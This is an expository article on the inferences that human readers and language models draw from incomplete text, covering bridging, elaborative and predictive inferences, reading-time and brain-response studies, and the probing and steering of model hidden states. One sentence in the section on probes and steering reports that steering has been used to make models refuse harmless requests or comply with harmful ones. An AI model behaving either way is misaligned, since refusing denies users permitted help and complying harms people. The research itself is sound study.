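# Which inferences language and image models draw unprompted from incomplete input

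## What a text leaves out, and how people and models process it

In the psychology of reading, an inference is something a reader adds that the text does not state. Suppose a story says that Sharon, swimming near some rocks, stepped on a piece of glass and called desperately for help. The story does not mention a wound, yet most people would say that Sharon cut her foot. Psychologists have studied such inferences for about fifty years, largely by timing how people read and respond. More recently, researchers have asked the same questions about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and about programs that make pictures from short descriptions. They want to know which unstated things a model infers from its input, especially when nobody has asked it to.

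Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, used three versions of the Sharon story, with materials adapted from older reading research. The first says explicitly that she cut her foot. In the second, she steps on the glass and then calls for help, and the reader has to infer a cut or similar injury to explain the call. An inference that connects two statements in this way is a bridging inference. In the third, she steps on the glass and the next sentence says that she had been looking for a lost watch. A cut is still quite likely, but the sentence about the watch makes sense without it. A reader who infers the cut here draws an elaborative inference, which is plausible but not needed to connect the sentences.

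Both cases have the same sentence about the glass and the same inferred fact, that Sharon cut herself. They differ only in the next sentence, which determines whether a reader must infer the cut to make sense of the text. Elaborations could also continue indefinitely: Sharon was probably barefoot, she probably bled, she may have limped home. Presumably nobody infers all of this while reading.

Singer and Remillard (2004), in *Retrieving text inferences*, give another pair of cases. In the first, Valerie leaves early for a birthday party and spends an hour shopping at the mall. The party explains the shopping only if she is buying a present. In the second, the shopping is left out, so the present is still a sound guess but is no longer needed to connect the events. They also point out that an inference need not take the form of specific words. If an actress falls from the fourteenth storey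 (an example they take from the psychologists McKoon and Ratcliff), a reader may infer that she is dead, or only that something bad has happened. An experiment that tests for the word "dead" will miss readers who made only the vaguer inference.

Pictures also leave gaps. *Understanding Moment‐to‐Moment Processing of Visual Narratives* starts from the premise that no narrative can convey all of its events, and illustrates it with two panels from an old comic. In the first, the hero rises through a lake with a woman clinging to his neck. In the second, both are on the ground and he is starting to fly off, but the artist did not draw them landing. Filling such gaps seems to take effort. In *Text and picture integration during bridging information processing*, when the linking event was removed from written and pictorial stories, people took longer over the critical part and rated the stories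 as harder to understand. The delay is consistent with people inferring the missing event, but confusion would also slow them down.

### Requests as fragments

People who type requests into a chatbot also leave most things out. This isn't careless, since *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. A person who wants a week in China in July does not usually mention visas or the weather, but may well expect a travel assistant to bring them up. An image generator can leave even fewer gaps unfilled than a chatbot can, because a picture of a woman on a beach has to give her some age and the sky some colour.

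In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated only ten of them, and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a weather warning. Results also varied more than twice as much between prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

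These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. It is harder to tell what such a score means, because a model that opens every answer with a summary will please a user who wanted one but didn't say so, without having inferred anything about that user. Yang and colleagues themselves suspect that developers had trained the common format preferences into the models.

Ordinary correct answers raise the same problem. If a model reads the Sharon story and answers "yes" when asked whether she cut her foot, it may have inferred the cut at the word "help", inferred it only when asked, or relied on how often "glass" and "cut" occur together. Cai and colleagues added stories whose expected answer was "no", which guards against a model that says "yes" to everything but does not distinguish between these three possibilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu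 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. Finding out which gaps a model filled before it answered therefore requires some knowledge of the computation between input and output.

### How a language model processes text

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and has learned a list of numbers for each one. It works only with these lists, not with the letters themselves.

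The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the list at "She" can come to carry something about Sharon. A second step transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what is already there, as Barez and colleagues set out, so that for each layer

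new list = old list + result of attention + result of the second step.

The hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for a given token at a given layer. At the start it encodes little more than the token's identity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs for its prediction.

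That prediction assigns every token in the vocabulary an estimated probability of coming next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Each hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point, so the one at "help" can depend on the glass, which came earlier, but not on a question that comes later.

The probabilities give researchers a measure of how unexpected a word is. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

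surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose that after "Sharon stepped on a piece of" a model gives "glass" a probability of 1/4 and "cake" a probability of 1/1,024. Then "glass" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "cake" has 10. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) puts the average English word at about 10.5 bits based on word frequency alone, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,500. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals, as in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026). If the three tokens of "preposterous" had probabilities of 1/256, 1/4 and 1/2, the word's surprisal would be 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 bits.

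Surprisal connects models with readers. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal, and reading time rises linearly with surprisal, according to the studies Ehara cites. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains that the theory concerns human readers' expectations, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use language models as stand-ins. Surprisal can also test for inference. If a model has inferred that Sharon cut herself, a later sentence about her bandaged foot should have lower surprisal. But the word "glass" alone might lower the surprisal of "bandaged". The experimenter therefore needs to show that the effect is larger than a lexical baseline, which measures what can be predicted from the individual words without combining them.

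Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the text the model processes next, so all later steps can use an intermediate result once it is written down. An inference in the chain of thought is easy to see, but a model may also make inferences in its hidden states without writing them down, so a missing inference is only weak evidence that the model didn't make it.

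Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. Chang and Bergen describe two common methods, which are further training on curated examples of good responses and reinforcement learning that rewards responses people are predicted to prefer. Post-training can change what a model infers from a message and when it infers it. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which reports Anthropic's research on its Claude models, gives one example of a difference in timing. A user mentions having taken a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. The researchers used a technique that lists the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later. In the post-trained model, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while it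 was still processing the user's message. In the version with pretraining only, they appeared once it had begun to write a reply.

### Probes and steering

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them, but it is worth analyzing because it contains more information than the next-token prediction reveals. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists grammatical structure and factual knowledge among the things researchers have recovered from hidden states.

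Researchers usually test what information a model's hidden states contain with a probe, a simple classifier. To build one for injury, a researcher would collect many passages in which somebody gets hurt and many in which nobody does, record the model's hidden state for each, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the hidden state's values is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe then sorts new passages correctly, the hidden states contain information that correlates with injury.

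This result is weaker than it sounds. The probe may have relied on words like "glass" and "knife", which the lexical baseline would again test for. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself, using the hidden state only as input. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Barez and colleagues call the difference selectivity. If it is low, the original accuracy is little evidence about the model.

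Even a selective probe with a good baseline shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found clear cases of this in models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image where the objects were, but replacing those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Another test is to delete the information a probe relies on and see whether performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier deletion experiments in which a probe's success was a poor guide to how much the task depended on the property. If performance doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold the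 same information somewhere else.

Steering is a more direct test of use. In its simplest form, the researcher averages the hidden states for passages with a property, subtracts the average for passages without it, and adds some multiple of the resulting direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

steered state = hidden state + strength × direction.

If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on it. Researchers have used this method to make models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

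In a related experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "soccer" was at the top of their readout. To test whether the "soccer" pattern influenced the answer or only reflected Claude's choice, they replaced it with an equally strong "rugby" pattern. Claude then answered that it had been thinking of rugby, which indicates that the pattern influenced the answer.

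Steering also has weaknesses. A direction found on one task may fail on another, and Barez and colleagues warn that adding it can disturb several things at once or produce the right behaviour by an unintended route. Pushing a model towards "injury" shows that it would respond to such a state if it had one, but researchers still need the probe to test whether the Sharon story puts it in that state.

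### Three questions about an inference

For any gap in a text or a request, one can ask whether the model draws the inference at all, whether it does so without being prompted, and whether the inference affects what the model does.

Evidence on one of these does not settle the others. Cai and colleagues could show whether a model's answers distinguish a needed inference from a plausible one, but they had to ask whether Sharon cut her foot, and the question may have prompted the inference. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with human readers, because it is hard to get a response without presenting something to respond to. In a language model, information flows only forwards, so a researcher can avoid this problem by inspecting the hidden state at the word "help", before any question has entered the text. If information about the cut is present there, and the lexical baseline cannot account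 for it, the model has drawn an unprompted inference, one that was neither requested in the input nor needed for the answer.

A model may draw such an inference without it affecting the reply. For example, a user might write that they have just stepped on glass at the beach and ask for the nearest café. A probe might find "injured" in the hidden state even though the reply gives only directions to the café. The model may have reasonably inferred that the user wanted coffee, or the information about the injury may never have reached the layers that shaped the reply. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives reason to take the second explanation seriously, since it found that models represent a speaker's intent more reliably than they act on it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the hidden state and check whether the reply then gives directions to a clinic.

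## Bridging, elaborative and predictive inferences, and how they are detected in readers

As the Sharon story showed, whether an inference is bridging or elaborative depends on the surrounding text. A predictive inference is an elaborative inference about what happens next. Readers need bridging inferences but not elaborative ones, though "need" can mean two things.

*Elaboration during text comprehension* (DiCecco, 1983), a dissertation on how readers fill gaps, distinguishes inferences that follow logically from those a text needs to hang together. If Randy forced Ed to clean the fish tank, it follows that Ed cleaned it, but if Randy only asked him to, Ed probably did. The psychologists Harris and Monaco proposed testing whether an inference follows logically by adding a denial and seeing whether the result still makes sense. "Randy asked Ed to clean the tank, but Ed didn't clean it" makes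 sense, while "Randy forced Ed to clean the tank, but Ed didn't clean it" does not. An inference is bridging if the text needs it to hang together, whether or not it follows logically.

In *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, Clark and Haviland (1977) explain how listeners connect a sentence to what came before it. A speaker who says "The beer was warm" assumes that the listener knows which beer. The listener searches memory for that beer and attaches the new information, its warmth, to it. If the previous sentence mentioned only picnic supplies, the search fails, and the listener has to make a bridging inference that the supplies included beer. This inference isn't logically necessary, since picnic supplies don't always include beer, but without it the sentences seem unrelated.

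A listener can draw a bridging inference without believing it. On hearing "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too", a listener works out that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest, but may well disagree. Sometimes several bridges are possible. A listener who is told that Mavis liked Marvin very much, and that what he did was give her a diamond brooch, could infer that he gave it because she liked him or to make her like him. Clark and Haviland guess that listeners look for the most direct bridge and assume no more than they must, but don't have a firm account of how listeners choose.

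Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose Tom drives his car to work. The car must have an engine, so the engine passes the test for a logical inference. The inference is still elaborative, because nothing in the story depends on it and most readers presumably never think about it. If the next sentence is about the engine making a strange noise, the reader has to connect that engine with Tom's car, and the inference becomes a bridge. The warm beer is the opposite case, because readers could not be certain that the picnic supplies included beer but had to infer it to follow the text.

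An unmentioned instrument is usually less certain than a car's engine. Somebody who stirs coffee probably uses a spoon, but a pencil would do, and the story makes sense even if the reader infers neither. Inferring the spoon is therefore elaborative. It isn't predictive, because it concerns how the stirring happens and not what happens next. Singer and Remillard cite evidence that readers may still store an elaborative inference when there are few plausible alternatives, as when the bird in a Thanksgiving story is almost certainly a turkey.

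Highly predictable events are the hardest to classify, because they feel necessary. An actress who falls from the fourteenth storey could land in a safety net, so her death doesn't follow logically, and if the story stops there, no connection between sentences depends on it either. Inferring her death is therefore predictive. The same inference can also be predictive for one reader and bridging for another. If a bomb falls from a plane and hits the ground, and the next sentence begins with "The explosion", a reader who inferred the explosion when the bomb landed drew a predictive inference, while a reader who inferred it on reaching the word "explosion" drew a bridging inference. Both end up with the same understanding, so a question at the end won't distinguish them, and a researcher has to find out when the inference happened.

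### Reading time

Haviland and Clark published the best-known measurement of bridging in 1974. They showed 68 two-sentence sequences to 16 people, who pressed a button when they felt they had understood each sentence. In one sequence, Horace got either some beer or some picnic supplies out of the car, and the second sentence was "The beer was warm". No participant saw the same second sentence twice. Clark and Haviland report that people took an average of 835 milliseconds over the second sentence when the first had mentioned the beer (or its equivalent in the other sequences), and 1,016 milliseconds when they had to infer its presence.

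The faster version also contained the word "beer" twice, and the repetition alone might have made the second sentence easier. Haviland and Clark ran the experiment again, replacing the sentence about picnic supplies with one about Horace being especially fond of beer, which repeats the word but doesn't introduce any particular beer. People still took longer when they needed a bridge (1,168 milliseconds against 1,031), so repetition can explain at most part of the original difference.

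A third experiment, with 27 people, used words such as "again" and "too", which also presuppose something. People took 1,323 milliseconds on sentences such as "This Christmas he got drunk again" when the previous sentence had described the earlier occasion directly. They took 1,397 milliseconds when it had not, for example when it mentioned only that Larry had gone to a lot of parties last Christmas.

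We would expect these delays if bridging takes time, but reading time measures how much work a sentence requires without identifying the work. McKoon and Ratcliff raised this objection in 1980. *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences* (Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman, 2011) describes an experiment that illustrates it. People read that a boy called Joey was punched again and again by his brother, that his brother became furiously angry with him, or that Joey went to a neighbour's house to play. They then read that the next day Joey's body was covered in bruises. After the sentence about the angry brother, readers have to infer that he hit Joey. Yet people took longest after the sentence about the neighbour, which offers no obvious explanation for the bruises. Slow reading can therefore also come from looking for a connection and not finding one.

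Recall followed a different pattern from reading times. When people were later given a cue and asked to recall the sentence about the bruises, they remembered it best if they had read about the angry brother. The original researchers thought that working out the missing event had made people process the sentence more deeply. The recall results are better evidence of an inference than the reading times, because confusion alone would probably have helped recall most in the neighbour version.

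Another weakness is that most of these experiments timed whole sentences. A delay over "The beer was warm" doesn't show whether the reader made the bridging inference at "beer" or only at the end of the sentence.

In 1979, Singer used the extra time that bridging takes to test whether readers infer the instrument of an action. People read that a boy had cleared the snow from the stairs, followed by "The shovel was heavy". If they had already inferred a shovel, they should have read the second sentence as easily as when the first had mentioned one, but DiCecco reports that they took over 100 milliseconds longer. They were about equally slow when the first sentence said that the boy hated working with a shovel, which uses the word without introducing a particular shovel, so repetition of the word did not explain the difference. Singer concluded that readers don't infer the instrument while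 they are reading about the action.

### Memory and later questions

Earlier memory tests had suggested the opposite. Paris and Lindauer found that "scissors" was a good cue for recalling a sentence about an athlete cutting out an article for a friend, and took this to mean that readers had inferred the scissors and stored them with the sentence. In 1978, Corbett and Dosher obtained the same result, but found that "scissors" was also a good cue for a version in which the athlete used a razor blade. People who read that version had little reason to infer scissors, so the cue presumably worked during recall, by making them think of cutting things out. Corbett and Dosher concluded that readers don't infer even obvious instruments unless they need to.

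Other researchers did find evidence that readers store instruments, and the question remained open. Garnham suggested in 1982 that memory tests may not be able to settle it. Even if a text mentions a likely instrument, readers may not store it, because they can easily work it out later. A story in which somebody stirs coffee with a spoon and one that leaves out the spoon would then produce the same memory, whether or not readers thought of a spoon in the second story.

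Questions after reading have a similar problem, because people may draw an inference only after they finish the text. In an experiment by Thorndyke, people read about the owner of a hamburger chain who feared that his love of french fries would ruin his marriage. He later joined a weight-loss group in one version and saw a marriage counsellor in another. People then picked out which of several sentences they had read. In the weight-loss version, they wrongly accepted inferences like "The hamburger chain owner was very fat" 58% of the time, compared with about 25% in the counsellor version. However, in the weight-loss version they also accepted 40% of unneeded additions, such as his getting his fries for free. Before the test, they had also rated each story for comprehensibility and imagery, and DiCecco points out that they could have drawn the inference while reading, while rating the story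 or while taking the test.

Singer and Ferreira asked their questions immediately after each story. In one story, a spy called Bob threw his report into the fire, and in some versions the ashes then floated up the chimney. The ashes make the burning of the report a bridging inference, and people answered "Did Bob burn the report?" 218 milliseconds faster when the story mentioned the ashes. They may have been faster because they had already inferred the burning while reading. But DiCecco objects that "ashes" and "chimney" are also related in meaning to "burn", and that they make "yes" more plausible to someone who first considers the matter when asked.

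Testing readers after a longer delay doesn't show when they made an inference either. Keenan and Kintsch found that people verified stated information faster than implied information straight after reading, but equally fast 20 minutes later. Kintsch concluded that readers had stored both, and were faster with stated information at first because they remembered the exact words. But they may also have made some of the inferences during those 20 minutes.

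Singer and Remillard used a method that separates two ways of recognising a word. A person may recollect having met it in a particular place, or it may just feel familiar. In their first experiment, 154 students read sentences that either mentioned a mailman delivering a letter or left him out, and then read a separate list of words aloud. In a later test, one group had to say "old" to any word from either part. Another group had to say "old" only to words from the list, so if they recollected "mailman" from the sentences they had to say "new". Call the probability of recollection c, and the probability that an unrecollected word feels familiar a. Ignoring guesses, which the researchers estimated separately,

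"old" in the first group = c + (1 − c)a

"old" in the second group = (1 − c)a

and the difference between them is c. If the groups said "old" to 60% and 20% of the words from the sentences, for example, c would be 0.4 and a would be 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

Across the experiments, familiarity contributed almost nothing to the recognition of implied words. People also recollected implied words less often than stated ones, even when the implied word belonged to a bridging inference. In earlier work, bridging inferences had looked almost the same as stated ideas on measures such as response time. Readers may therefore respond to a bridging inference as quickly as to a stated idea but remember it less well.

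### Probe words

Researchers can detect an inference closer to the moment of reading by interrupting the reader with a probe word. McKoon and Ratcliff did this in 1986 with predictable events such as the actress's fall. After the text, the word "dead" appeared, and people had to say quickly whether it had been in the text. The correct answer was "no", but if they had inferred her death, the word should seem familiar and make them slower or more likely to answer wrongly.

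The story's words alone might produce the same effect, since reading about a fall could bring death to mind without any inference. McKoon and Ratcliff therefore compared each text with a control made of nearly the same words. The control for the actress text still mentioned the actress, the film crew and the fourteenth storey, but nobody fell. A lexical baseline serves the same purpose in tests of models. McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers infer such outcomes only minimally, perhaps as a vague sense that something bad has happened.

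Control sentences can't rule out that the probe word itself prompts the inference. A reader who hasn't thought about the actress's fate may see "dead", look back at the story and notice that the word fits. Because "dead" fits the fall but not the control, the results would be the same as if the reader had inferred her death before seeing the word. Kuperberg and colleagues raise this concern about probe words and questions that come after a passage.

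One remedy, used in some experiments, is to require an answer within about 300 milliseconds, which leaves no time for looking back. But Waring and Kluttz (1998), in *Effects of Task on the Activation of Predictive Inferences*, describe a drawback that earlier researchers had pointed out. Readers who know that they will have to recognise individual words quickly may concentrate on the wording, and inferring extra words would make recognition harder. The task may therefore also discourage inferences that readers would otherwise make while reading.

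In a naming task, people read the probe word aloud, and researchers time how long they take to start. After reading a story in which a vase falls, for instance, people may say "broke" faster. The task doesn't require them to compare the word with the story, so they are less likely to look back. But people can pronounce a word without processing its meaning, so a naming task may miss an inference they drew.

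McDaniel, Schmalhofer and Keefe (2001) note in *What is minimal about predictive inferences?* that people typically name a word for a highly predictable event faster when it immediately follows the sentence suggesting the event, but not when another sentence comes in between. One explanation is that readers think of the event only briefly. In their experiment, McDaniel and colleagues always delayed the probe word and varied the reading task. The advantage survived the delay when the task directed attention to the situation in the story, but there was no significant advantage when it directed attention to the text itself. They propose that readers store a predicted event only in their representation of the situation, but store stated information in their representation of the text as well. The usual loss of the advantage after a delay may therefore partly reflect what people are trying to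 do when they read.

Lexical decision is a third task with probe words. People see a string of letters and decide whether it is a real word, and they should accept "dead" faster if they have already inferred a death. But they may still check the string against the story, which would be sensible because a string that fits the story must be a word. Checking would bring back the problem that people may draw the inference only when they see the probe.

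DiCecco ran four experiments, using recognition and naming tasks, to test whether readers connect an inference with the rest of the text. In the first two, people read short stories that required a bridging inference. The concepts needed for the inference became more accessible, but DiCecco found no evidence that readers had connected them to their memory of the story. Two naming experiments with different stories gave similar results. A fast response to a probe word therefore shows at most that a concept has come to mind. DiCecco suggests that readers may store these inferences only after a delay, or may not store them and instead work them out again when necessary.

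Waring and Kluttz tried to hide the test altogether. Their 120 students read seven-sentence stories and then completed word beginnings with whatever came to mind, supposedly as a distraction before a true-or-false question. One story suggested that a vase had broken, so the beginning might be "br". The students gave the expected word 18% of the time after stories that didn't suggest the event. When a story did suggest it, they gave the word 30% of the time if the character's goal came in the sentence just before the event, and 28% if it came five sentences earlier. They gave it 43% of the time when a further sentence, such as one describing tiny pieces scattering across the floor, made the inference necessary for coherence.

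Students completed the word beginnings at similar rates whether their true-or-false questions were about the presence of a particular word, a fact or an inference. Waring and Kluttz take this as evidence that the predicted event comes to mind automatically, but they admit that word beginnings can also pick up mere association. That is a concern here because their control stories changed the event itself. In the control, the man only admires the vase, so the words that suggest breaking may be missing along with the event. The increase from about 29% to 43% is harder to attribute to association, because a pilot study had found that the final sentence alone didn't produce the inference.

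### Brain responses

Researchers can record electrical activity from the scalp instead of asking readers for a response. The most useful signal for inference is the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is smaller when the word fits what came before, so if a reader has already inferred an explosion, the word "explosion" should produce a smaller N400.

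In an early experiment of this kind, St. George, Mannes and Hoffman had people read about a hostess cooking a turkey. In one version, she forgot it in the oven and her guests were disappointed with the ruined meal. In another, she put it in the oven and argumentative guests ruined the meal. Both versions ended with a sentence saying it was too bad the turkey was burned. The N400 across that sentence was smaller when she had forgotten the turkey, which suggested that readers had already inferred the burning. But the researchers averaged it over every word in the sentence, and Kuperberg and colleagues object that "burned" could itself have triggered an inference.

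Yang, Perfetti and Schmalhofer (2007), in *Event-Related Potential Indicators of Text Integration Across Sentence Boundaries*, measured the brain's response to a single word near the start of a sentence, before later words could help. Sixteen students, all skilled readers according to a reading test, read 120 passages at one word every 600 milliseconds. In one passage, the second sentence always began with "The explosion". The first sentence said that a bomb had exploded, that it had blown up, only that it had hit the ground, or that it was safely in storage on the ground.

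Compared with this fourth version, the N400 to "explosion" was smaller after "exploded" and "blew up", but not when the passage said only that the bomb had hit the ground. The readers apparently hadn't predicted the explosion strongly enough to make the word easier to process. True-or-false questions followed a quarter of the passages, and at least one asked whether the bomb had exploded when it hit the ground, which if anything should have encouraged the inference. The result doesn't rule out a vaguer prediction, and an experiment with 16 readers could easily have missed a small effect. It also doesn't show that the readers failed to make a bridging inference once they saw "explosion", since they had to connect the word to the bomb somehow.

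The smaller N400 after "blew up" is also ambiguous. Readers may have connected the explosion to an event they already had in mind, but "blew up" and "explosion" are close in meaning, and that similarity alone could have reduced the N400. To remove this kind of difference, Kuperberg and colleagues wrote three-sentence stories in which the last sentence was closely, moderately or not at all causally related to the first two. They used latent semantic analysis, which estimates how related words are from the texts in which they occur, to match the word associations across the three versions.

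One of their stories ended with Jill having sunburn on Monday. In the closely related version, readers could explain this by knowing that fair skin burns without sunscreen. In the moderately related version, they had to infer that Jill had forgotten her sunscreen. The N400 was largest in the unrelated stories and, in most comparisons, intermediate in the moderately related ones. For words at the end of the sentence, however, some electrodes showed it reduced as much in the moderately related stories as in the closely related ones. Word association can't easily explain these differences, because the researchers had matched it across the three types of story.

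This is some of the stronger evidence that readers use causal knowledge within a few hundred milliseconds of seeing a word. It doesn't show whether they inferred the cause before the word appeared or as soon as they saw it, so it can't by itself distinguish a predictive inference from a very fast bridging inference. The participants also had to judge how related the sentences in each story were, which gave them a reason to look for causes. Yang and colleagues asked participants to read for ordinary comprehension and found no sign of the inference at the critical word, although their passages also differed in other ways.

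Some bridging may show up later than the N400. In Burkhardt's experiment, people read that a student had been shot, killed or found dead, and then that the press had reported something about a pistol. The less the first sentence implied a shooting, the larger the positive voltage change after the usual time of the N400. The N400 did not show this effect. Burkhardt interpreted the later response as the work of adding new information to the reader's picture of events.

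### Less-skilled readers

Most of these experiments tested university students, and the Yang experiment selected skilled readers, so their results may overstate how much other people infer. *How logical reasoning mediates the relation between lexical quality and reading comprehension* (2016) cites evidence that people with weaker comprehension have more trouble with elaborative inferences that take effort than with those that come easily.

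Urrutia, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates in the time course of inferences*, recorded brain responses from Chilean university students taking a course to improve their reading comprehension. They recruited 63 students and analysed data from 58. The students read two-sentence stories about familiar, less familiar or neutral situations, and then made a lexical decision. In one familiar story, a student preparing for an exam opened his book, and after three hours was sure that he knew the material; the inferred word was "study". In the less familiar version, a police officer studied a photograph of a thief.

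At the end of the second sentence, the N400 was larger for familiar stories, which is surprising because a familiar situation should make words easier to fit into the story. Urrutia and colleagues think these readers were struggling with individual words and could make little use of the wider story. That is possible, but the experiment had no skilled readers for comparison, so it can't show that the pattern is specific to weaker readers. About a third of the students had also scored above the cut-off on one of the two reading tests. The researchers matched the sentences' final words for length and frequency, but the words themselves differed between stories.

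McKoon and Ratcliff (2017) emphasise in *Adults With Poor Reading Skills and the Inferences They Make During Reading* that researchers using behavioural tests have to consider both speed and accuracy. A weak reader who is slow to agree that the actress died may not have inferred it while reading, or may have inferred it at once and then been slow to read the question or cautious about answering.

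## Automatic and strategic inference in human readers

Psychologists call an inference automatic if readers make it during ordinary reading, and strategic if they make it because a task, question or goal calls for it. Early experiments mostly studied one kind of inference at a time, such as what tool a character used or what would happen next. In the early 1990s, two groups of researchers tried to say in general which inferences are automatic. They agreed on many simple cases and disagreed mainly about inferences about causes and characters' goals.

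### The minimalist hypothesis

McKoon and Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis in *Inference During Reading* (1992). It applies only to people who read without a special goal or strategy, and holds that they automatically make only two kinds of inference. The first are those needed to connect the statements they are processing together, usually two or three neighbouring sentences, which gives the text local coherence. The second are based on information that is quickly and easily available, either because the text has stated it or because it is common knowledge. These readers therefore end up with much less than a full picture of the situation. Readers with a purpose may infer more, but they build on these minimal inferences.

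Two sentences can be about the same person and still lack local coherence, for example if Tom Jones plans to see the dentist in the first and a plane flies over him in the second. McKoon and Ratcliff therefore also counted a missing cause as a break in local coherence. They allowed that readers may turn to slower, deliberate problem-solving when easily available information can't repair the break.

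Their example of reading without a special goal was reading a magazine on an aeroplane. They accepted that people usually have goals, especially when they read to learn something, so the hypothesis describes the minimum that readers infer, not what they typically infer.

Clegg (1996), in *Character Status as a Constraint on Inference*, describes some evidence supporting the claim that readers connect neighbouring statements. In one text, a burglar looks over a garage, and three sentences later either "the criminal" or "a cat" slips away from a streetlamp. In a later recognition test, seeing "burglar" helped people recognise "streetlamp" if they had read the version with the criminal. They had apparently worked out that the criminal was the burglar and linked him to the streetlamp in memory.

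The new experiments were designed to show that readers don't make connections across a whole story when neighbouring sentences already fit together. In one experiment, people read pairs of stories of about 600 words, in which a character had to achieve several smaller goals to reach a larger one. They then judged whether test sentences were true. If readers had connected the outcome with the goal, a test sentence about the goal should have sped up their response to a test sentence about the outcome that came right after it. The goal sentence did speed up responses more than a sentence from the other story, but no more than a sentence that had appeared next to the goal. Responses were fastest after a sentence from near the outcome.

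Another experiment used shorter stories with a causal gap. In one, Diane wants to lose weight and decides to cycle, but her bike is broken and she can't afford a new one, so she goes to the grocery store to buy grapefruit and yogurt. The broken bike doesn't explain the trip, so readers have to go back to her original goal to make sense of it. After stories like this, people recognised the word "weight" faster than after a version without the gap.

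In the contrasting story, Curtis has an injured arm that needs a workout before a big match. His friend refuses to play, so he goes home to study videotapes of his serve. This makes sense without an opponent, but it doesn't exercise his arm. If readers were keeping track of the overall goal, they should have noticed this and found "workout" easier to recognise. Instead, their responses were slightly slower, though not significantly.

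The Diane result is fairly convincing. The Curtis result is less convincing because, as Clegg points out, studying your serve is a good way to prepare for a big match. A reader who had followed Curtis's goals closely might have found nothing wrong. Trabasso and Suh, who had found connections between distant goals and outcomes in their own experiments, complained that McKoon and Ratcliff had chosen the causal links in their stories by intuition, without first testing them on readers. They also objected that the argument rested on null results, which an insensitive experiment will produce whether or not readers make the inference.

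### Readers in search of explanations

Graesser, Singer and Trabasso set out the rival theory in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994). They called it constructionist, after an older idea that readers build a mental model of the situation a text describes rather than just storing its statements. Its central principle is a search after meaning, in which readers try to form a representation that suits their goals, is coherent locally and across the whole text, and explains why the actions and events occur. Graesser and Kreuz had already proposed the same elements in *A Theory of Inference Generation During Text Comprehension* (1993), and added that an inference can be supported by several sources of information at once.

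Whether the theory predicts an inference depends mostly on whether the inference helps explain what happens in the text. Diane's wish to lose weight explains why she buys grapefruit, so readers should infer or recall it. It is just as certain that she walks to the right aisle and pays at the till, but the theory doesn't predict these inferences because they only fill in how she buys it. Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso distinguish why characters act from how they carry out their actions in a passage included in *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), a set of Vanderbilt University course slides. The theory also doesn't predict most inferences about consequences, because what happens next seldom explains what has just happened.

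Evidence for the search comes from sentences that follow each other naturally and seem to need no inference. In one of Singer's experiments, people read that someone either poured water on a bonfire or put the water down beside it, and then read that the fire went out. After the pouring version, they were faster to confirm that water extinguishes fire. The difference remained when the question came only at the end of a short story. Readers seem to have used their knowledge that water extinguishes fire to check that the pouring explained the result.

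The two theories make the following predictions for somebody reading a story without a special task.

| Inference | Example | Minimalist | Constructionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a phrase refers to | "The criminal" is the burglar | Yes | Yes |
| Cause of an event | Somebody hit Joey, who has bruises | If neighbouring sentences don't connect without it | Yes |
| Goal behind an action | Diane buys grapefruit to lose weight | If neighbouring sentences don't connect without it | Yes |
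| Link to a goal stated much earlier | Curtis's videotapes won't exercise his arm | Not if neighbouring sentences already connect | Yes |
| What happens next | The falling actress dies | At most vaguely | Mostly no |
| How somebody acts | The coffee-stirrer uses a spoon | No | No |
| Where things are and how they look | The position of the furniture | No | No |

The minimalist column has a general exception. Readers may make any of these inferences if the information is easily available, and much of the dispute was about what counts as "easily available".

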